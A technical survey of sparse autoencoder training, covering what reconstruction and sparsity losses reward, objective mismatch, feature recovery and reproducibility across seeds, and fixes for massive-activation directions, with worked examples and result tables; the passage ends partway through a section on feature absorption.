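# Objective mismatch in sparse autoencoder training: what reconstruction and sparsity losses reward, and how to correct them

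## What sparse autoencoders are trained to do and what they are used for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts a person can interpret. Its training loss measures how accurately the SAE rebuilds the signals and how few parts it uses. The loss does not measure whether the larger network uses those same parts, and much of the recent dispute over SAEs is about how much that omission matters.

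### Activations, features and superposition

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The individual numbers are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so interpretability researchers look at directions in the space of activations instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept the model represents has its own direction, called a feature, and an activation is the sum of the features present, each scaled by its strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

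A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. If the directions may overlap slightly, it has room for exponentially more, a point that O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, draw from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Superposition is a network's use of that extra room: it stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. In symbols,

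$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j f_j, \qquad N > n,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $f_j$ the direction of the $j$-th feature, $a_j \ge 0$ its strength on this input, and $N$ the number of features.

This leaves $N$ unknown strengths and only $n$ equations, so even someone who knew every $f_j$ would find infinitely many sets of strengths that add up to the same $x$. The usual solution is to assume sparsity, meaning that only $k$ of the $N$ features are active at once, with $k$ much smaller than $N$. For suitable directions, only one such set of strengths then fits $x$. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that with a million features and 100 active at a time, a nonlinear search can recover the strengths from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model has a width of around 4,096, which is enough for the search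 but far too small for the linear method. A network may therefore store a feature linearly even though no linear formula recovers it accurately.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has to estimate both the directions and the strengths from activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation into a code, and its decoder turns the code back into an activation:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

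The code $z$ is a vector of $m$ numbers, one for each hidden unit, or latent. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the $m \times n$ encoder matrix, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the $n \times m$ decoder matrix. $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries of $z$ to zero. The columns $d_1, \dots, d_m$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary. Each $d_j$ is the SAE's candidate for some true $f_j$, and $m$ is usually many times larger than $n$.

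In the older standard version $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \,\big].$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values, weighted by $\lambda$. The columns of the dictionary must have length one. Dorrell (2026) explains in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that without this constraint, training could shrink the latents and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

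A TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty and trains on $\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$, often with a small extra term to revive latents that have stopped firing. Its $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a batch of inputs, so one input may use more latents than another. JumpReLU sets latents to zero when they fall below a threshold.

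Two numbers usually describe the result. L0 is the number of active latents per input, on average. Explained variance is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean activation. The true directions $f_j$ appear in neither number, and in neither loss.

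### One pass in place of a search

SAEs descend from dictionary learning, a much older technique. Its classical form, for activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$, is

$$\min_{W,\, b,\, z_1, \dots, z_T} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \Big[ \lVert x_i - W z_i - b \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z_i \rVert_1 \Big],$$

again with columns of length one. Every code $z_i$ is a free variable here. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the procedure as two nested problems. The inner one searches for the best code for each activation while the dictionary stays fixed, and the outer one improves the dictionary given the codes.

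An SAE replaces the inner search with a single pass through its encoder. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the work of searching is done once, during training, instead of being repeated for each input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the code the encoder returns and the best code a search could find. O'Neill and colleagues prove that for an encoder of this form the gap cannot be zero across all sparse inputs when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. Before $\sigma$ is applied, the encoder's $m$ outputs are a linear function of an $n$-dimensional vector, so they span at most $n$ dimensions, and applying $\sigma$ to each output separately cannot make them match every true code. In a small synthetic test with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features, searching separately for each input's code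 produced codes whose correlation with the true ones was over 10% higher than the SAE's.

The form of the encoder also limits which concepts an SAE can find. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary and a TopK latent fires inside a wedge. A concept whose region has a different shape may get no latent of its own.

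Some designers keep the encoder simple because they worry that a powerful one would extract features the network itself never uses. O'Neill and colleagues think this is too restrictive, given how many layers of computation produce an activation. On GPT-2, features from an encoder with one hidden layer had a median automated interpretability score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for an ordinary SAE. This is good evidence that features from stronger encoders can be interpretable, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 uses them, since a feature can be easy to describe and still play no part in what the model does.

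### Four things "faithful" can mean

OpenAI has trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic has reported latents related to deception, bias and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet. People train SAEs for different purposes, which call for different kinds of faithfulness. Some researchers have hoped for a complete list of a model's features, which they could use to check, for example, that the model will never lie. Others want to steer a model by turning a latent up or down, or to detect a concept by monitoring a latent.

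The complete list requires feature recovery, which means that the learned directions or codes agree with the true ones. Researchers usually count a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction has a high cosine similarity with it (the cosine of the angle between the two). This requires knowing the true features, which in practice means using synthetic data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per sample and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the TopK version recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

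Steering depends on functional importance, which is how much a direction matters for the network's output. End-to-end training, the subject of *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), targets this directly by scoring that output. Recovering a feature's direction does not guarantee functional importance. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a toy network that represents 22 features well in eight dimensions, matched each feature to its closest dictionary direction, and then removed the matching latent to see what changed. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 recovered features were inert, meaning the latent never fired when the feature was present. This happened even where the two directions agreed almost perfectly, so the fault was in the codes rather than the dictionary. In a well-trained SAE, the number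 of inert features was two. These counts come from a toy network, but the same audit of a published GPT-2 SAE found that one of seven recovered features was inert.

For detection, it may be enough that the SAE preserves linear readouts. A linear readout is a linear predictor fitted to activations to predict some variable, such as the sentiment of a review, and the SAE preserves it if the code predicts the variable equally well. In tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, predictors fitted to TopK codes of Gemma-2-2B activations averaged 94.6% accuracy, against 95.6% for those fitted to the raw activations. But accurate prediction is weak evidence of recovery. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with the directions or the encoder weights frozen at random values, or with the directions kept close to random ones. On a test that predicts known concepts from individual latents, these baselines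 scored 0.69 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

The last meaning is reproducibility, which requires two training runs that differ only in their random seed, and so in their starting weights, to learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features had a close counterpart in the other run. This matters less if the unstable features are also unimportant, which is roughly what Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found across 96 SAEs on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Deleting unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than deleting stable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features.

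However, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite for models in which a single direction accounts for at least 93% of the variance in the activations. Under TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the 50 most important features reappeared less often than the average feature, by 7 to 53 percentage points. Under ReLU with an L1 penalty, 95–100% of them reappeared. Important features are therefore not always more reproducible, and the training objective affects how reproducible they are.

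### Objective mismatch and the failures that resemble it

Let $\Theta$ be the set of all SAEs that a given architecture, dictionary size and sparsity budget can express. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the expected training loss of an SAE $\theta$ over the whole distribution of activations, and $F(\theta)$ its score on one chosen meaning of faithful. Objective mismatch is the case in which some $\theta'$ in $\Theta$ is more faithful than every minimiser of the loss:

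$$F(\theta') > F(\theta^*) \quad \text{for all } \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

Even perfect training on unlimited data would then produce the wrong SAE. Mismatch is always relative to $F$, so the same loss may work for someone who wants readouts but not for someone who wants the true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the cleanest example. Their synthetic data have 50 perpendicular features, some of which tend to occur together, with an average of 11 active at a time. When they allowed an SAE only five active latents, it learned latents that blended correlated features. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built by hand from the true features. With a budget of 11, training found the true features, so the data did not cause the blending. The encoder was also strong enough, since it can read off each perpendicular feature with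 one dot product. The optimiser doesn't explain the result either. In a five-feature version, they started training at the correct dictionary with the budget set slightly too low, and gradient descent moved away from it. They also prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum when the budget is below the true number of active features. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. At a fixed sparsity, the dictionary that reconstructs best can be one whose directions each mix several concepts.

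Real cases are rarely this clean, and three other failures produce much the same symptoms.

Non-identifiability means that several dictionaries fit the data and satisfy the stated assumptions equally well, but only some are faithful. In a synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, groups of true features lay in a low-dimensional region. Different training runs recovered the region but divided it into different directions. A new loss could favour one division, but that preference would come from the loss, not the data. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which sparse data determine a single dictionary.

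Poor optimisation means that training fails to reach a better solution under the same loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw signs of this. When they began training with a budget of two and gradually raised it to the correct 11, the SAE kept many wrong features, apparently stuck in a local minimum. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to local minima, but their evidence would also fit the explanation that different dictionaries are equally good.

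When the true features are known, comparing the full training loss of the true SAE with that of the trained one can distinguish most causes of failure. If the trained SAE has the lower loss, the training objective is mismatched. Equal losses suggest that the objective favours neither SAE. If the true SAE has the lower loss, the optimiser has failed, though there may be other problems too. Reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish these cases. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 training runs on synthetic data with errors close to the floor, yet none recovered all 256 features, the matched fraction stayed below 4%, and the codes were about ten times denser than the true ones. Errors this low are compatible with either a bad loss or a stuck optimiser.

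The remaining failure is the amortisation gap, where the encoder is too weak to compute the best code. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested for it by keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with a search for the best code for each input. Recovery hardly improved. The same search with the true dictionary reached about 97% accuracy on a prediction task with unfamiliar combinations of features, so they concluded that the learned dictionary was the bottleneck. This test doesn't rule out the encoder as a cause, because the encoder and dictionary train together and a weak encoder can make the dictionary worse during training. O'Neill and colleagues found that classical sparse coding learned dictionaries about 10% better than the SAE's in their small setting. But the classical method also failed with 5,000 features in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, so a weak encoder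 cannot fully explain the poor dictionaries.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) ask when an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will end with the same features as one trained on all of it. They prove that the two dictionaries converge on each other if both SAEs use the same loss, there is enough data for sampling error to vanish, the optimiser approaches the minimum, and that minimum is unique up to reordering. These conditions don't require the minimum to be the right one, so all four can hold while the loss is mismatched.

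A better loss is the obvious remedy for objective mismatch, but it may also repair the other failures. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes an experiment on GPT-2 with Gated SAEs, in which separate parts of the encoder decide whether a latent fires and how strongly. The usual sparsity penalty acts only on whether a latent fires. Adding a penalty on the latent values themselves raised the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared across seeds from 11% to 98%, at slightly lower reconstruction error and slightly higher L0. Changing the loss thus removed most of a disagreement between seeds that might have been blamed on local minima or the data. This agreement does not establish that GPT-2 uses the features the runs now share.

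## What squared reconstruction error rewards

An SAE can rebuild an activation perfectly from a code that is badly wrong. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. The true strengths are $a = (0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$, and the features' directions are the columns of

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

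The second and third columns are exact opposites, so those two features largely cancel in the activation:

$$x = Da = (0.5,\; 1.0 - 0.8) = (0.5,\; 0.2).$$

Suppose the SAE has the correct dictionary $D$, and its encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each column of $D$. The dot products are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2, so the code after ReLU is $z = (0.5, 0.2, 0)$. The reconstruction $Dz = (0.5, 0.2)$ equals $x$, so the reconstruction error is 0.

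The code is far from the true one, at a squared distance of $(1.0 - 0.2)^2 + (0.8 - 0)^2 = 1.28$, and its strongest feature, at 0.5, is the weakest active feature in the true code. The loss does not penalize these errors. Both codes have a reconstruction error of 0, but the true code is less sparse, with an L0 of 3 instead of 2 and an L1 of 2.3 instead of 0.7, so the wrong code has the lower loss under any penalty on L0 or L1.

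The two codes differ by $(0, 0.8, 0.8)$, and the dictionary maps that difference to zero because equal amounts of opposite features cancel. Every code of the form $(0.5,\; 0.2 + t,\; t)$ with $t \ge 0$ therefore produces the same activation. The true code has $t = 0.8$, but L1 is $0.7 + 2t$, which is lowest at $t = 0$. No method could recover the true $t$ from this activation alone, so a different loss would help only if it used other information. The layers that read the activation cannot recover $t$ either, because they also receive only 0.5 and 0.2.

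Cui and colleagues' other example adds a fault in the encoder. Three directions lie 120 degrees apart, and the true code is $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$. The same kind of encoder returns $(0.3, 0, 0)$, with a squared reconstruction error of 0.03. A search with the same dictionary would find $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, which reconstructs the activation exactly. Every entry of that code is still 0.3 too low, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. A stronger encoder would therefore fix the reconstruction but still miss the true code. Both examples depend on several features being active at once, and Cui and colleagues prove that the codes are correct when features are so sparse that this almost never happens.

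### What it costs to leave out a feature

In these examples the SAE had a latent for every feature. When there are fewer latents than features, the SAE with the lowest squared error leaves out the features whose omission adds the least error, and this increase is easy to calculate for each feature.

Suppose the features have perpendicular directions of length one, and one of them is active with probability $p$ at strength $a$. Without a latent for it, the reconstruction misses a vector of length $a$ whenever the feature is active, and misses nothing otherwise. The expected squared error therefore rises by

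$$\Delta = p\,a^2.$$

The decoder's bias can absorb the feature's average contribution, which lowers the expected error from omitting the feature to $p(1-p)a^2$, but this reduction is negligible for a rare feature. If the feature's strength varies, $a^2$ becomes the mean squared strength. If feature directions overlap, other latents can reconstruct part of the omitted feature, which also lowers the error.

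Strength counts for much more than frequency in this formula. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) designed synthetic data in which some features are rare and strong, firing on 2% of inputs with a typical strength of 1.0, and others are common and weak, firing on 20% with a typical strength of 0.2. The costs of omitting them are

$$0.02 \times 1.0^2 = 0.02 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.20 \times 0.2^2 = 0.008.$$

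The weak feature fires ten times as often, but omitting it adds less than half as much to the average squared error. It would have to fire on half of all inputs to add the same amount.

Squaring can make a rare, strong feature count for more than a frequent, weaker one. A feature that fires at strength 100 on 5% of samples has a mean square of 500, while one that fires at strength 10 on half of them has a mean square of 50. Oozeer and colleagues use this example but mistakenly say that the second feature has the larger L2 norm. They worry more broadly that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which rare, strong latents take places that weaker but more consistent ones could have used. The arithmetic makes this plausible, but their synthetic test is unfinished. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 99% of the variance and their own method did much worse, but they had not yet measured which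 features either one recovered.

The quantity $p\,a^2$ does not depend on how the network uses the feature. If two features are equally frequent and equally strong, omitting either adds the same reconstruction error, even if one determines the next token and no later layer uses the other.

### Common features first

If all features have the same strength, frequency alone determines which ones reduce squared error most. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats SAE training as a problem of allocating latents. In its simplest case, every feature has strength one and needs one latent. Omitting a feature that fires with probability $p$ then adds $p$ to the expected loss, so the best SAE with $N$ latents covers the $N$ most frequent features. If the $i$-th most frequent feature fires with probability proportional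 to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. Real SAEs also improve along a power law as they grow.

Synthetic experiments suggest that a feature's frequency affects whether an SAE learns it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a framework for generating artificial activations, warns that very rare features are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, their TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them, far more than when frequencies varied. But frequency cannot be the only factor, because BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered almost none even when all features were equally common.

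Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a version of the frequency rule for SAEs that have to learn the directions as well. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the $m$ most frequent. Take any dictionary of $m$ directions whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers feature $i$ whenever

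$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ depends on neither $m$ nor the total number of features. The theorem requires the right number of active latents, and it requires that no feature always accompanies another. It also requires active features to have strengths on a comparable scale, which is why frequency appears in the condition and $a^2$ does not. The guarantee is modest. If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $i^{-2}$, it covers a number of features that grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, although many more were recoverable in simulations.

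Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE, and more common features were more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal components, which also minimise squared error but without sparsity, shared a median of 1%. Sparsity therefore seems to account for much of the stability.

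These results help balance Paulo and Belrose's finding that only 30% of features reappeared under a new random seed, but the two percentages measure different things. The 70% describes a small SAE, whose latents should mostly match common features, while the 30% covers all 131,000 latents of a large one. Persistence also doesn't mean that the small SAE has separated its features properly. In one 4,096-latent SAE, a single latent fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, which the largest SAE represented with separate latents.

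### Where the frequency rule breaks down

The frequency rule assumes that one latent fully reconstructs a feature. But some features may need more than one dimension, and then extra latents can keep reducing the error on a feature the SAE has already found. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as they added latents, each covering a shorter arc, and leveled off only after they had added dozens.

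Using more latents to represent a common feature competes with learning rare ones. Suppose a circular feature is present on 10% of inputs, and one more latent would reduce its error by 0.01 each time. The average error would fall by $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$, the same as from covering a new feature of strength one that fires once in a thousand inputs. In one simulation where the most frequent feature was of this kind and all the others needed only one latent each, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points also varied in their distance from the circle's centre, the SAEs stopped adding latents for the circle early, so the problem may be small if real features vary in strength too.

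A shortage of active latents creates a different incentive, which is to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this in the experiment where the true dictionary had the higher squared error, and a small calculation explains why. Let feature 2, with strength one, be present in a fraction $q$ of the inputs where feature 1 is active, and suppose the SAE can afford only the latent for feature 1. If that latent's direction is purely $f_1$, missing feature 2 costs $q$ on average. If the direction is $f_1 + c f_2$, the cost becomes

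$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$. At $q = 0.5$, mixing halves the error.

The decoder's offset can supply feature 2's average level across all inputs. The best $c$ is then roughly $q$ minus that average, so it is negative when feature 2 is rarer than usual alongside feature 1. This matches Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiments, in which latents picked up positive amounts of positively correlated features and negative amounts of negatively correlated ones. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter". Most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together, so such contamination could be widespread.

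### One direction with nearly all the variance

Massive activations, the extreme case of something rare and strong, are enormous values in a few coordinates of the activation vector at a few token positions. Early layers write them, and they draw later layers' attention to those tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan studied ten language models in which massive activations cause one direction to account for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. This is the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. In GPT-2, only about 1.4% of tokens have exceptionally large activations, yet PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance. Leaving out the first token of each text reduces its share to 4%.

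Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance, and let $U$ stand for unexplained variance, which is one minus explained variance. Squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so

$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1 U_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\, U_{\text{rest}}.$$

Errors along PC1 are so expensive that a trained SAE makes almost none, and they contribute less than 0.3% of the total error. Setting $U_{\text{PC1}}$ to zero gives

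$$\frac{U_{\text{rest}}}{U_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

Delisle and Tan call the right-hand side the dominance factor, which matched their measurements to within 0.2%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.888% and the factor is about 890. The SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

The dominance factor by itself distorts evaluation but not training, because once an SAE has reconstructed PC1, minimising the total error is the same as minimising the error on the rest of the activation. PC1 does harm training by using up latents. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1 in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On ordinary tokens, the number was about three in GPT-2 but 27 in Qwen, which leaves Qwen's SAE far fewer latents for everything else.

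The size of this imbalance varies widely among published SAEs. In Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen3-8B, the fraction of variance left unexplained in the early and middle layers was 92–220 times as high outside PC1 as it was overall. Excluding the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths reduced this ratio to about 1.03. The ratio was typically 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2, and between 1.02 and 1.05 in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. OpenAI rescales every activation to the same length before encoding it, which removes most of the imbalance.

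### Why TopK runs disagree about the same direction

PC1 also explains why the most important latents in TopK SAEs reproduce poorly across training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In the most affected models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no close match in another training run.

Most of the unmatched latents are what Delisle and Tan call tiles, which are partly aligned with PC1 and rebuild it when several are combined. Each SAE had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use, and almost none reappeared in another run.

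TopK permits this because it limits how many latents are active and puts no price on their size. Let the activation be $x = a v$, where $v$ is the unit direction of PC1 and $a$ is positive. One latent pointing along $v$ can rebuild it. So can two latents with directions

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $v$. If both latents have the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their $u$ components cancel and the sum is exactly $a v$. Every choice of $u$, and every angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, gives zero error. With 64 active latents available, spending two instead of one costs nothing, so different seeds can end up with different tiles.

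The same construction shows how such arbitrary latents can look important. Removing one of the pair leaves the other's $u$ component uncancelled, which gives a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$. At 60 degrees this equals $a^2$, the same as the error from removing both, and at larger angles it is higher. In GPT-2, removing only the part of each top-50 latent that lies outside PC1 did 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole latent. A latent's importance by this measure is therefore partly a side effect of how the SAE happened to divide PC1.

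The two tiles reconstruct PC1 as well as a single aligned latent does, but they incur a larger L1 penalty because their activations sum to $a/\cos\theta$ rather than $a$. More generally, the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, with equality only when all the vectors point the same way. One aligned latent therefore reconstructs an isolated PC1 with the smallest L1 penalty.

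For an isolated direction, then, this is non-identifiability, but it is less clear that real SAEs face an exact tie. When Delisle and Tan initialized one latent along PC1 in GPT-2, the median number of tiles fell from 65 to one and recurrence among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%. But unexplained variance outside PC1 also rose, from 14.9% to 16.5%, and about a quarter fewer latents remained in use. Either tiling helps reconstruction, or this initialization made training go worse.

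### Removing the direction or penalising large latents

One of the two repairs Delisle and Tan tried was to remove PC1 before training. They subtracted each activation's PC1 component, trained a TopK SAE on what was left, and added the component back to the SAE's output. Adding it back is necessary because deleting PC1 from Qwen-2.5-7B's activations raised the model's next-token loss from 2.58 to 8.44. The table gives their results for five of the models. The last two columns show the percentage of latents that reappeared in another run, before and after removing PC1.

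| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance, total | Explained variance outside PC1 | Top 50 reappearing | All latents reappearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 6.0 → 99.5 | 47.8 → 61.4 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% | 5.5 → 73.0 | 46.6 → 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% | 39.5 → 94.5 | 66.2 → 68.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 77.4% | 6.0 → 92.0 | 62.9 → 58.7 |
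| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 92.0 → 94.5 | 58.1 → 60.6 |

Reconstruction also improved, but the gain was large only in Qwen, where unexplained variance outside PC1 fell by 34%, compared with 0.8–4.9% in the other models. Passing activations through an SAE makes the language model's predictions somewhat worse, and removing PC1 reduced that damage by 44% in Qwen. The method stores one extra number per token, but when the number of active latents was cut from 64 to 63 to offset this, it kept almost all of Qwen's reconstruction gain and 68–80% of the gain in three other models.

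The new top-ranked latents were also more useful for steering. Delisle and Tan picked five of the top 50 and used them to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". This never worked with the ordinary SAEs in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen, but with PC1 removed it worked 7%, 38% and 2% of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, it worked about 64% of the time either way.

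Much of this does not require a new SAE. Delisle and Tan also kept the ordinary SAEs and left latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then reappeared, and steering worked about as well as with the retrained SAEs. In GPT-2, ignoring the first token when ranking latents alone raised recurrence from 5.5% to 70%. The original SAEs therefore already contained important, reproducible latents, but the tiles ranked above them.

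The other repair keeps PC1 in the data and adds an L1 penalty to the TopK loss. On GPT-2, a penalty weight of 0.3 raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. The two numbers researchers usually report barely changed. The average number of active latents fell from 64.0 to 63.5, and unexplained variance outside PC1 stayed at 13.9%.

The penalty did not work quite as the theory suggests, however. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. But 72% of them now reappeared in other runs, up from 3%. PC1 was still spread across many latents, but the penalty seems to have made that division more consistent between runs.

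The penalty also needs careful tuning. In a second GPT-2 experiment with somewhat different training settings, the same weight of 0.3 left only 53 latents in use, with fewer than one active per token on average, and the SAE explained none of the variance outside PC1. On Pythia-1.4B, weights from 0.1 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 10 left only about eight active latents and 54% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

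Whitening goes further than removing PC1 by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) compared 40 SAE configurations with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. With whitening, explained variance fell by about 5%, while accuracy at predicting known concepts from single latents rose by about 7%. The paper describes undoing the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so the original weighting of directions may still apply. If so, the benefit comes from easier optimisation or from applying the sparsity rule to whitened data.

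Delisle and Tan also tried whitening on Qwen. It reduced the error outside PC1 by 39%, slightly more than removing PC1 did with the same number of stored values. But total error rose to 2.4 times its original level because training no longer prioritized PC1. Removing PC1 avoids this by passing that component through exactly.

Neither repair makes the average latent much more reproducible. With PC1 removed, 44% to 68% of all latents reappeared in another run, and the share fell slightly in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. The L1 penalty of 0.3 raised that share from 46% to 57% in GPT-2. PC1 accounts for the instability among the top-ranked latents, but most of the disagreement between seeds must have other causes.

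## What sparsity penalties reward

Many codes can rebuild an activation, and squared error doesn't determine which is the true one, so researchers rely on sparsity to identify it. Their argument has three premises, none of which holds in general: only a few features are active on any input, the sparsest code that rebuilds the activation exactly is the true one, and training with a sparsity penalty finds that code.

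### How sparse the features are

We can't directly count the features active in a language model, and an SAE's sparsity is poor evidence of their number because the objective can make a dense variable look sparse. Dorrell shows that when activations vary along a single line and the L1 penalty is small, the optimal code uses one latent if the variable is at its lowest value on more than half of the inputs. Otherwise, it uses two latents pointing in opposite directions, one for values above the median and one for values below it. A variable that is always active then appears as two latents that each fire on at most half of the inputs. Sun and colleagues had found such pairs in Gemma 2 among latents that fire on 10–50% of inputs, and the pairs disappeared when latents could take negative values.

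If the features are sparse and the dictionary is known, sparsity can identify the code. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between two directions in the dictionary. A theorem by Donoho and Elad (2003), which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite, guarantees that a code with fewer than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$ active entries is the unique sparsest code. At $\mu = 0.1$, the guarantee covers up to five active features. This is a worst-case bound, and a search often finds the right code with many more active features. But an SAE also has to learn its dictionary, and a different dictionary may allow a sparser code than the true dictionary does.

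### Absorption

Suppose a model has a general feature $p$, "starts with S", and a specific feature $c$, "the word *short*". Their directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength one when active. Since "short" starts with S, $c$ never appears without $p$, and the activation for "short" is $p + c$. The table compares the true dictionary with one that replaces $c$ with the merged direction $m = (p+c)/\sqrt{2}$.

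| Dictionary | Code for other S words ($p$) | Code for "short" ($p+c$) | L0 on "short" | L1 on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| $p$ and $m$ | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

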